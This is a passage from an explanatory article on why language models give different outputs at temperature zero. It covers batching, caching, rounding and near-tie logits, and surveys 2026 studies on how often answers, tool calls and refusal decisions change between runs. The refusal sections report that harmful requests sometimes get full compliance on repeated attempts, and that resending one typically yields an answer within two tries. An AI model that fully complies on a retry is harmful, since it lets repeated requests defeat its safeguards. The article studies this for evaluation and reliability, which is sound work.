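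Thinking Machines give the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens. If 80 tokens are in the cache and 48 are new, a kernel that handles the two groups separately needs five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. A kernel that processes all 128 tokens together needs four, so it groups the sum differently even though the text is the same. Batch-invariant kernels prevent this by adding in the same order however the server divides the text, but in vLLM, for example, the operator must switch them on, as vLLM's *Batch Invariance* explains.

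### Other things that change the result

**Prefix caching.** Many requests begin with the same text. The shop's refund agent sends its policy with every message, so a server can save work by keeping the policy's keys and values and reusing them for the next customer. The reused values may come from a pass that computed a different number of tokens together, with different rounding. *Same Request, Different Answer* found that this can change outputs even when every request runs alone. Whether the policy is still in the cache depends on who called earlier and how much the server has deleted since, neither of which is part of the request. Some servers give the caller a little control. For example, llama.cpp, one of the two serving programs in the study, reports how many prompt tokens came from the cache and lets a request switch reuse off.

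**Expert routing.** Some large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small routing network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. A server may limit how many tokens one expert can take from a batch. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking providers' outputs, points out that if other customers' tokens have filled an expert, a token that would normally go there may be treated differently. The content of other people's requests then affects the answer, and the change can be much larger than a rounding error. Such limits don't affect every server. Thinking Machines, for example, got identical text from a mixture-of-experts model by replacing only the kernels.

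Large models are often split over several graphics processors, each of which holds a slice of the weights and computes part of every sum. The number of processors therefore changes how the terms of each sum are grouped. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* proposes kernels that keep the same order of addition within and across processors, regardless of how many there are. Without such kernels, the way processors exchange their partial sums can also make results depend on the batch. In ring all-reduce, a common scheme, different parts of the data start at different processors, so a token's position in the batch can affect the order in which the processors add its partial sums.

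**Hardware and library versions.** NVIDIA does not guarantee bit-identical results across versions of cuBLAS, since a new version may implement an operation differently. In the manual for a related library, it also warns that the same function with the same inputs may give different bits on a different chip architecture or with a different number of threads. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) distinguishes this from variation within one server, because two implementations can each reproduce their own results exactly and still differ from each other.

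| What changes | When it can change |
|---|---|
| Batch size and the lengths of other requests | Between two calls to one endpoint, with load |
| Division of a prompt into chunks | Between two calls, with load |
| Contents of the prefix cache | Between two calls, with earlier traffic |
| Competition for experts | Between two calls, if the server limits expert capacity |
| Position in the batch | Between two calls, if the server uses stream-K, split-KV or a ring all-reduce |
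| Number of processors sharing the model | Between deployments |
| Type of processor | Between deployments |
| Kernel and library versions | Between deployments, or after an update |

An endpoint is the web address where a caller sends requests, and a deployment is one installation of the model on particular machines with particular software. The last three rows assume that each endpoint leads to a single deployment. But *DiFR* notes that large providers often run a mixture of processor types and software behind their services. If the shop's first call goes to one type of machine and its second to another, the two calls can differ in the same ways as calls to separate deployments.

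## How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

Under greedy decoding, most rounding differences don't change the text. The text changes when the two most likely tokens have nearly equal logits and rounding reverses their order. From that token on, the two runs continue different texts.

### How close is too close

Suppose a change in serving conditions can raise or lower any logit by at most e, and the two highest logits are z₁ and z₂. In the worst case, the leader falls to z₁ − e while the runner-up rises to z₂ + e. The leader stays ahead if

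z₁ − e > z₂ + e

or z₁ − z₂ > 2e. The other candidates start no higher than z₂, so they cannot overtake the leader either. The greedy choice is therefore safe whenever the top two logits differ by more than 2e. In the toy support agent, `lookup_order` leads by 1.15, so its lead is safe as long as rounding moves each logit by less than 0.575.

The top token can also stay the same when the gap is smaller, since rounding may move both logits in the same direction. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a paper on running one model in different number formats, states that the top token changes if and only if some competitor's logit rises relative to the top token's by more than the original gap between them. If changes in the gap can be measured directly, the factor of two is therefore unnecessary.

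Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, derive the 2e condition and set their safety margin at twice the measured noise. But they measured the noise on the gap itself, so their margin is twice as wide as it needs to be. Their noise figure is also a 99.9th percentile, so about one change in a thousand is larger.

Rounding to BF16 can turn a tiny change in a logit into a much larger one. BF16 has seven mantissa bits, which divide the range from one power of two to the next into 128 steps. Between 16 and 32, each step is 16/128 = 0.125, so a logit can be 20.000 or 20.125 but nothing in between. Suppose the logits for two tokens, "approve" and "decline", are 20.063 and 20.061 before rounding. The halfway point is 20.0625, so BF16 stores them as 20.125 and 20.000, and the decoder picks "approve". If adding the same numbers in a different order gives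 20.062 for "approve", both logits round to 20.000, and the decoder picks whichever token comes first in the vocabulary. If the new order also raises "decline" to 20.063, the decoder picks "decline".

Yuan and colleagues report a case in which two runs on the same question diverged at one token. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The ratio of the probabilities in the first run is 49.75/43.91 = 1.133, or e^0.125, so the two logits were 0.125 apart, which is one BF16 step. In the second run they were practically tied.

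### How often near ties occur

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how often batching changes a model's top choice for the next token. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on fixed passages of text and recorded its top choice at each position, first with each passage alone and then in a batch of 32. Because the passages were fixed, a change at one position could not affect the next. Nothing changed when they repeated the run with each passage alone.

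| Format | 99.9% of changes in the gap were no larger than | Top token changed, out of 32,640 positions |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.375 | 320 |
| FP16 | 0.047 | 45 |
| FP32 | 0.000055 | 0 |

The BF16 figure in the middle column is exactly eight times the FP16 figure, as expected from a format with three fewer mantissa bits. In a separate FP16 test, all 62 changed tokens were among the 1,405 positions where the gap was below 0.05, and none of the other 31,000 or so changed.

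*Vega-Fafnir* (2026), a study of servers that use a small model to propose tokens, found a similar concentration. It compared five sources of rounding noise at 5,253 positions. At 53 of them, at least two of the sources led to different top tokens. The gap was 0.25 or less at 94.3% of those 53 positions, compared with 4.5% of all positions.

The prefix-caching study *Same Request, Different Answer* shows how quickly the risk falls as the gap widens. The figures below compare runs that reused cached work with runs that recomputed it, using a model that stored each weight in about four bits.

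| Gap between the top two logits | Positions | Positions where the token changed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 |

Nearly nine in ten positions had a gap above 3, and none of those changed. But four tokens with gaps between 1 and 3 did change. A threshold of 0.05 would have caught every change in the FP16 test but would miss most of the changes here, so a gap that is safe on one server may be too small on another.

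A test can easily miss the problem. With BF16 passages of 512 tokens, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no change in the gap at batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. With passages of 384 tokens, the gap never changed at a batch size of 32, but it changed at more than half of the positions at batch sizes of 8 and 16. They attribute this to the kernels the software chose for those shapes.

Training the model to keep its top two logits further apart made near ties less common. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share of answers that differed between batch sizes of 1 and 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, while accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The remaining changes occurred at the same typical gap between the two logits as before, 0.125, so the training did not make the model any less likely to change its answer when a near tie occurred.

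### After the first changed token

Once one run of the refund agent has written "I can" and another "I have", they no longer have the same input. Their logits can then differ by whole units instead of a few rounding steps, so the next words may differ even where neither run has a near tie. Sometimes the runs still end up with the same meaning, for example after "the" replaces "that", but sometimes they produce different arguments.

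As with random sampling, a longer text has more places where two runs can first diverge. In every run, most of the risk comes from the few tokens where the top two candidates have nearly equal scores, because a rounding difference is too small to change the choice when the gap is wide.

Thinking Machines showed this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. They generated 1,000 tokens each time and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, ending "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

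Both continuations at the first split are true. That split accounts for very little of the variety, since the 992 texts that began the same way split many more times. The most common complete text appeared only 78 times, so two texts picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. When the researchers replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence that the original kernels caused the variation on that server, but the results from one prompt aren't enough to predict how many versions another would produce.

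Reasoning models are more vulnerable to rounding differences because they write a long derivation before they answer. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two candidates for the next token in these models often have nearly equal probabilities. According to them, *LLM Stability* (Atil and colleagues, 2024), an early systematic measurement of variation under supposedly deterministic settings, found that longer outputs were less consistent.

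### One test on twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, on five sets of mathematics and programming problems with greedy decoding. They ran each set in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two types of graphics processor (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two processor counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32).

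The table gives their results for one of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. AIME'24 is a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition for American school students, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Measure across the 12 configurations | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24: standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| AIME'24: average standard deviation of answer length, in tokens | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
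| AIME'24: problems on which the texts differed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| AIME'24: average position of the first difference | token 46 | token 430 | none |
| MATH500: standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| MATH500: average standard deviation of answer length, in tokens | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| MATH500: problems on which the texts differed | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
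| MATH500: average position of the first difference | token 65 | token 395 | token 1,826 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points comes from AIME'24, a test of only 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation amounts to fewer than three problems. A model with an independent one-half chance of answering each problem correctly would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. The 9.15 figure is also a rough estimate from 12 runs, with an error of about 2 points either way. On MATH500, almost every output differed in BF16, but accuracy varied by only about 1 point because gains and losses on individual problems largely cancelled out.

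More digits did not always help. For the other reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, accuracy on AIME'24 varied more in FP16 (6.00 points) than in BF16 (4.60). FP32 nearly removed the variation, but not always completely. On the hardest programming problems, the texts still differed on 24.4%. The table's figure for MATH500, 5.8% of problems, comes from the paper's appendix, while the main text gives 2.2%.

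The effect on length is large. The paper's abstract mentions a difference of up to 9,000 tokens, but that figure is an average of standard deviations, so two runs on one problem can differ by more. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens. The two ordinary models were limited to 2,048, and the length of their AIME'24 answers varied by an average of 211 and 119 tokens in BF16. A customer who pays by the token can therefore be charged quite different amounts for the same question.

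These figures come from comparing different configurations, whereas repeated calls to one service would normally differ only in batch size. When Yuan and colleagues varied only the batch size, keeping the processor type and count fixed, the standard deviation on AIME'24 in BF16 ranged from 3.3 to 13.5 points. Each standard deviation is based on only three runs, so the results show that batch size alone can change the score, but not by how much it typically does.

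Averaging several sampled answers gave steadier scores than a single greedy run. With 16 answers to each AIME'24 problem at temperature 0.7, the standard deviation of the average score across six configurations was 1.7 points in BF16.

### Changes in the probabilities themselves

Two runs can produce identical text even when their token probabilities differ, so Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities directly in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran four open models in BF16 on three NVIDIA processors and one from Huawei. For each setting, they ran ten test questions 50 times each, in batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16 filled up with other questions. They compared the probabilities of the candidate tokens up to the point where any of the runs first diverged.

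Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the probability. The difference comes from softmax. With only two candidates, the leader's probability is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the leader's logit minus the other's. Widening the gap by 0.125 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.531, but raises 0.99 only to 0.991.

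About 90% of the recorded probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The first figure is weak evidence that outputs are stable, because the data cover the ten most likely tokens at each step, and most of those had almost no chance of being chosen. The rare large changes matter more because they affect the steps where more than one token has a real chance of being chosen.

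The variation was similar across all four models, all four processors, and versions of one model ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that if one model's answers change more often than another's, it is probably because that model has more near-ties between possible next tokens or writes longer answers.

It may therefore be possible to estimate from a single run how exposed a prompt is to rounding differences. The shop could record the top two probabilities at the token where its agent begins to approve or refuse a refund. If they are 0.97 and 0.02, rounding is very unlikely to change that token, but if they are 0.48 and 0.46, it easily could. However, one run can only reveal near-ties in the text it generated. If an earlier token changes, the agent may reach the decision through different wording, with probabilities that the shop did not record.

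Findings differ on whether larger batches increase variation. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found less. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no effect, with the typical change in the gap varying by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. The three groups used different models, software and comparisons, so we don't yet have a good basis for telling a customer that a quiet server or a busy one is safer.

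### Requests sent one at a time

*Same Request, Different Answer* sent every request alone, so that other customers' requests couldn't affect the output. Its main test was 80 tasks that a model works through in several steps, using software tools. Each task took about ten requests, and each request repeated the conversation so far, so the server could reuse much of its earlier work. The study compared runs that reused this work with runs that redid it, all at temperature zero.

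For Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, the two kinds of run diverged on 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and on 82.5% with four-bit weights. These are averages over ten random orders of the tasks. The 16-bit rate also depends on the serving software, and was 62.5% for the same model on vLLM.

Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, could cause more changes by producing more near ties or by making the rounding differences larger. The study's results support the second explanation. Near ties, with gaps below 0.1, made up about 0.6% of positions in both formats, but the median change in the gap rose from 0.028 with 16-bit weights to 0.16 with four-bit weights. Converting the four-bit weights back to 16 bits and running them through the 16-bit kernels reduced divergence to 33.4%, so most of the increase came from the arithmetic that llama.cpp uses for quantized weights. Other serving software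 may behave differently.

This qualifies the claim in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that the chance of a changed token depends mainly on how often a model has near ties, and much less on how much error builds up inside it. The claim fits comparisons between tokens on one server, where rounding differences are similar in size. Between the two weight formats, near ties were about equally common, but the rounding differences changed in size.

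Single questions were much less affected than tasks with many steps. With 16-bit weights, the text differed on 3.5% of school mathematics problems, about a tenth of the rate for the tool tasks. In a tool task, a changed token can alter a command, the altered command can return different data, and every later request includes that data. One run of the refund agent might look up the order and find that the kettle is two years old, while another first asks the customer for a photograph.

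In 20 of 1,300 comparisons on the mathematics problems, one run got the right answer and the other did not. The run that reused cached work was right in 13 of these and wrong in seven. The study detected no change in overall accuracy.

### Repeated calls to commercial models

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested the outputs that paying customers get. He sent 70 prompts to seven commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and reached each model through two services. Each prompt asked whether public documents about a blood glucose meter met a stated requirement, and the model had to return a label, such as "Satisfied", with a reason and quoted evidence. He repeated each prompt five times on each of two days, with temperature zero and a fixed seed wherever the service accepted those settings.

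None of the 14 combinations of model and service returned identical output for every prompt, and in 12 of them at least one label changed. In most of these cases, sampling was probably the main cause, rather than rounding, because the models were still sampling. Eight of the 14 rejected temperature zero, and their full output varied on all 70 prompts. Four others, all from Google, accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it.

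Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero without hidden reasoning. Through Anthropic's own service, its output varied on 31 of 70 prompts within one day, and its label changed on four. Through Amazon's cloud service, its output varied on two prompts and its label never changed. Rounding is a plausible cause, and different serving conditions could explain the difference between the services, but Suzuki could not inspect either company's servers.

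In one test, an open model, Gemma 4 31B, ran on a single graphics processor and received the same prompts from eight senders at once. With ordinary kernels, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the label varied on five. When only the kernels were changed, to batch-invariant ones, each prompt produced the same output every time.

In a smaller study, *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, Lee (2026) asked three commercial models for exercise plans in six clinical scenarios at a requested temperature of zero. Only 27.5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 120 plans were unique texts, while GPT-4.1 varied its wording but kept the meaning consistent. These differences alone are weak evidence about rounding, since a model may repeat itself because it has few near-ties between candidate tokens, because its servers run more consistently, or because the service returns stored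 responses.

On the second day of testing, Suzuki found changes that had not appeared on the first. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of each prompt on each day, but the label changed between days for one prompt through one Google service and for two prompts through the other. The model's name stayed the same. If the shop had tested its refund agent on that model in a single afternoon, it could have recorded perfect agreement and still received a different decision the next day.

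## How often the decision itself changes

In Suzuki's test of an open model, the wording varied on most prompts, but the label changed on only a few. The refund agent can reword a refusal without breaking its contract, so counting different texts greatly overstates how often repeating a request changes whether the postcondition holds.

*Ask Again* (2026) studied ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity as search tools by asking each the same questions many times. At most 0.062% of pairs of answers to the same question had identical text. But the recommendation lists in those pairs had an average similarity of about 0.95 for ChatGPT and about 0.69 for Gemini, on a scale where 1 means identical lists.

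Researchers have measured refusal of harmful requests more closely than most other decisions. They send a model requests it should refuse, and a second model, the judge, labels each response. If a contract requires refusal, a changed label can mean that the model violated a postcondition.

### Refusal across seeds and temperatures

The largest of these measurements is in *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public collections to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled every response as a refusal, partial help with warnings, or full compliance.

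A prompt counts as flipped if its labels are not all the same. The table gives the percentage of prompts that flipped.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

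The last column is higher partly because 20 runs are more likely than five to include differing labels. If each run of a prompt has an independent 5% chance of getting an unusual label, the labels will differ about 23% of the time across five runs and about 64% of the time across 20.

Because a single odd label makes a flip, Larsen also defines a stability index, which is the share of runs that received the most common label:

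stability index = (runs with the most common label) / (all runs)

One request for a copyrighted passage got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones, so its index is 10/20 = 0.50. A prompt with 19 refusals and one partial answer scores 0.95. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8. By that standard, 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts were unstable, depending on the model. This is less than half the share of prompts that flipped.

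The index measures consistency and not safety. A model that helped with every harmful request in all 20 runs would score a perfect 1.

### Borderline requests

Most of the instability came from requests where it is unclear whether the model should refuse. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword. The 112 copyright requests had an average index of 0.568, and 89.3% of them were unstable. The 15 requests about self-harm averaged 0.990, and none was unstable. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful.

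The category figures are only approximate. The unstable prompts in copyright, hacking and misinformation add up to about 132, more than the total Larsen reports for any model. But this discrepancy is too small to explain the contrast between copyright and self-harm. If refund decisions vary as refusals do, the shop's agent will fairly reliably refuse a refund for the two-year-old kettle, but its decisions will vary on a parcel returned on day 31 because the post was late, where the policy text may not settle the matter.

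A contract also needs a rule for partial answers, or no one can tell whether a postcondition held. When refusal, partial help and full compliance were labeled separately, an average of 24.9% of prompts across the four models got different labels in different runs. The figure falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. So even under a lenient contract that forbids only full compliance, about one prompt in nine produced outputs that met the contract in some runs and broke it in others.

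A promise about every possible output is harder to keep, because one bad run breaks it. Larsen found that the model fully complied at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, or 13%. He estimates that someone who kept resending one of these requests would typically need two attempts to get a full answer. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools, also found that repeating a test exposed further failures in every model it covered.

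### Labels that change when the text does not

Some of the flips come from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and so could give different labels to the same response. Larsen checked this using prompts whose five temperature-zero responses were byte-identical. Qwen 2.5 had 154 such prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels on nine of them. At least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature zero therefore came from the judge.

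Nine is a minimum, because the check covers only the 18% of prompts whose response text repeated exactly. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would give mixed labels to about 51, which is more than half of 81. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to only one of 643 prompts. But many of the responses to those prompts may be short standard refusals that are easy to label, so the judge may have done worse on the other 233. Larsen could not run the check for Gemma 3 or Qwen 3.

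The measured flip rate also depends on the judge. When Llama 3.1 70B labelled the responses of Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of prompts flipped, compared with 27.3% when Claude labelled them. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of responses from the two models they both labelled. Keeping only those responses lowered the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against attributing the whole drop to judge noise, since the filter also removes responses that really were borderline.

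Newer judges may be more consistent. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 comparison questions twice to each of five commercial models built for quick decisions. Four made the same choice both times on every question, and the fifth did so on 96% of them. Fifty questions are too few to rule out that the four change their choice a few percent of the time, and choosing the better of two answers is a different task from labelling a refusal.

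### Refusal when only the batch changes

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (May 2026), Kadadekar combined four experiments, keeping the temperature at zero and varying the serving conditions instead.

The initial experiment used three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and batch sizes from 1 to 32. It included safety prompts, such as harmful requests and questions that test for bias, and capability prompts, which test knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. An automatic scorer labeled the responses. The capability prompts served as a control, because refusals would not be especially fragile if batching changed both kinds of label equally often. Batching changed 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of capability labels.

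A reviewer then checked 63 of the apparent changes by hand and confirmed only 17. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as cases where the model refused both times in different words. Correcting for these errors implies an overall rate of about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected rate for capability prompts. Scoring errors may therefore explain much of the apparent gap between safety and capability prompts, since free-text refusals are harder to score automatically than multiple-choice answers.

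In a larger experiment with 15 models, safety labels changed about as often as capability labels (0.94 times as often). The rate varied from 0% to 2.39% between models, and the type of safety training did not detectably predict it. The direction of the changes differed between the two experiments. In the larger one, 159 labels changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way, whereas in the initial experiment slightly more changes were towards the unsafe answer.

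Models whose text changed more often with the batch also had more safety flips, with a correlation of 0.909. Kadadekar recommends using text changes as an easily measured warning sign. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a fixed scorer gives the same label unless the text changes. This experiment also relied on automatic pattern matching, which the hand review had shown to mistake new wording for a new decision. A model whose wording changed more often would therefore have more false flips.

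Another experiment kept the batch size at eight and varied the other requests in the batch. It found no overall effect, but it could reliably detect only effects of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected rate of 0.16%. Kadadekar could also confirm for only 22.1% of cases that the requests had shared a batch. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the initial experiment.

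To test the cause, the last experiment reran 55 prompts whose labels had appeared to flip before, using the same models and type of processor throughout. With ordinary kernels, 22 labels and 25 texts changed, but none did with batch-invariant kernels.

This is strong evidence that the ordinary kernels caused those flips. Both runs used the same 55 fragile prompts, so the choice of prompts cannot explain the difference, and scoring errors cannot explain why the texts stopped changing. But 22 out of 55 does not measure how common flips are, because Kadadekar chose prompts that had already flipped. The result also covers only one version of vLLM and three small models, and the 0.16% estimate depends on one reviewer's judgement.

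### Why the temperature-zero rates differ

At temperature zero, Larsen reports flip rates of 4.9% to 12.0%, and Kadadekar reports 0.51% before review and about 0.16% after. The two papers differ in several ways in what they measured.

- **Labelling.** Larsen used three labels from a judge that sampled its answers, and nobody reviewed the flips by hand. In Kadadekar's initial experiment, hand review removed nearly three-quarters of the candidates.
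- **Prompts.** About one in eight of Larsen's prompts asked for copyrighted text, the least stable category. Kadadekar's safety prompts included bias questions as well as harmful requests.
- **Number of runs.** Larsen counted any disagreement among five runs, while Kadadekar compared one serving condition with another. If four of five labels agree, only four of the ten possible pairs of runs differ. Larsen's average of 7.8% therefore corresponds to a rate of at least 3.1% between two runs.
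- **What varied.** Larsen changed the seed, which has no effect on a greedy decoder, so any change in the text came from serving conditions that he did not control. Kadadekar changed the batch on purpose.

The models also differed in size, so it isn't possible to say how much of the gap each difference explains.

A third estimate falls between the two. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated tests on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. Only 12% to 58% of responses repeated exactly, but 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed. A judge model set to temperature zero gave each response a yes-or-no label. The researchers attribute the changes in text to batching. Their prompts included requests disguised with unusual characters, so results may differ for plain requests.

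For open models of this size, a reasonable first guess is that two temperature-zero runs get different refusal labels on 1% to 4% of harmful prompts, though careful labelling might lower that considerably. The overall refusal rate can stay nearly the same even when individual labels change. In the repeated tests for which Zhang and colleagues give separate figures, the share of harmful prompts refused moved by no more than 2 percentage points, because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

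### Sampling compared with batching

Larsen offers the best comparison on refusals, because the prompts, models and judge stayed the same while the temperature changed. The average flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature zero to 19.4% at 1.0. It rose more than fourfold for Llama, from 5.1% to 23.6%, but only by about half for Qwen 3, from 12.0% to 18.4%.

Judge noise inflates both averages, which makes sampling look less important than it is. If the judge accounted for 3 percentage points of each, the remaining rates would be 4.8% and 16.4%, a ratio of 3.4. Sampling therefore changes more decisions on single questions than the batch does. Setting the temperature to zero would remove well over half of the flips in these models, but not all.

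Kadadekar did not test sampling, so his paper does not show how its effect compares with the one he measured. Dividing Larsen's 19.4% by Kadadekar's 0.16% would not give a reliable ratio either, because much of the more than hundredfold difference reflects the studies' different labels, prompts and ways of counting.

Setting the temperature to zero may do little to make multi-step agents more consistent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repair tasks. They tested six combinations of model and agent software, each at temperature zero and at the temperature its developers recommend. The standard deviation of the overall score was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points at the recommended temperatures and 1.0 to 1.8 at zero, and it was not smaller at zero for any combination. Each standard deviation is based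 on ten runs through all the tasks, so the small increases at zero may be due to chance.

Results vary more on individual tasks than in the overall scores. For one agent at temperature zero, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts was 24.9 percentage points higher than the share solved in a single attempt, so the outcome changed between attempts on at least about a quarter of the tasks. The agent ran through Mistral's commercial service, where the researchers could not control how requests were batched.

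In one example at temperature zero, two runs of Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later inserted its new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole folder, found the right place and solved the task. For another agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature zero, so temperature zero delayed the split but didn't prevent it. Some of the variation may also come from the tools and the test environment, which can behave differently between runs.

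### Tool calls

An agent's most consequential decisions are often its tool calls, such as the refund agent's command to pay. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave 19 office tasks to six models from 2024 and 2025 and ran each task ten times at temperature 1.0. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input.

The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The arguments, meaning the values passed to each tool, were less consistent, at 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final texts matched exactly. Agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly where the order of tools was most consistent, compared with 61.2% where it was least consistent. Consistency of arguments had no detectable link with success, and many of the differences were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals.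 *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) similarly warns that comparing an agent's commands counts a harmless change in their order as a difference.

A change in arguments can still be unsafe for the shop. The refund amount is an argument in the call to the refund software, and changing it from 60 to 160 dollars breaks the postcondition even if the agent calls the same tools in the same order. An average over search phrases and date formats gives very little information about that risk.

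Tool calls also vary at temperature zero. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) includes 180 pairs of runs in which a model received identical prompts and tools, and the raw output matched in only 100. In some of the other pairs, the runs reached the same tools in different ways. In others, one run left out the formatting that marks text as a tool call, which could stop the software from executing the call.

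### Frontier models in 2026

In several tests, recent commercial models changed their decisions between repeats, though mostly with sampling on. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four frontier models for misleading rhetoric, such as personal attacks, sending each prompt five times at temperature 1.0. GPT-5.5 always refused 48.4% of the prompts, never refused 44.1%, and refused the remaining 7.5% on some repeats but not others. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave such mixed results on 1.6% of prompts and Grok 4.3 on 0.2%, but only because they almost never refused.

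These rates are lower than the 12.6% to 23.6% that Larsen found with five runs at the same temperature. The requests were different, so the gap doesn't show that larger models are more consistent. Many of Kanke's prompts openly described a plan to manipulate people or a political campaign, and GPT-5.5 refused nearly all of those.

Decisions other than refusal change as well.

- **Finding an error.** *CatchBench* (2026) asked models to name the step at which an agent's work had gone wrong. Two runs of Claude Opus 5 earned the same score but named different steps in 9 of 126 cases. Two runs of GPT-6 Astra differed in 6.
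- **Military choices.** *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked each question five times. All five answers matched on 43% of prompts, while 24% received a mixture of nuclear and non-nuclear choices. The share of mixed prompts ranged from 13% for Gemini models to 42% for DeepSeek models.
- **Rejecting an impossible task.** In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 impossible tasks in three runs, but only 12 in a later one. The prompts and the model's name had not changed. The test could not show whether Anthropic had altered the model or whether three runs had understated its normal variation.

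Even where a service accepts a temperature of zero, the decision can change between runs. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), GPT-5.1 Chat refused to score a pseudoscientific claim in some runs at temperature zero and scored it in others.

None of these tests isolated the effect of the batch. The shop can repeat a prompt on a frontier model and count how often its agent's decision changes, but it cannot tell from that count how many of the changes batch-invariant kernels would prevent.

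## Serving methods that make outputs repeatable, and their costs

A server operator can stop the batch from affecting the output by using batch-invariant kernels. When Kadadekar reran his fragile safety prompts with such kernels, all 22 label changes disappeared, and in the Feynman test by Thinking Machines they removed all the variation. Batch-invariant kernels are slower than ordinary ones because the server can no longer choose the fastest way to add numbers for its current load. In 2026 several groups proposed faster methods that keep more of the fast kernels and control something else, such as batch size.

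Engineers measure the slowdown by throughput, the number of tokens the server produces per second for all customers, and latency, the time one request takes. If servers lose 38% of their throughput, handling the same traffic takes about 60% more machines.

### One order of addition for every batch size

Thinking Machines replaced the kernels for the three operations that add up long lists of numbers. Their RMSNorm kernel adds up each token's list on one core at every batch size. Most cores are idle when the batch is small, but a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

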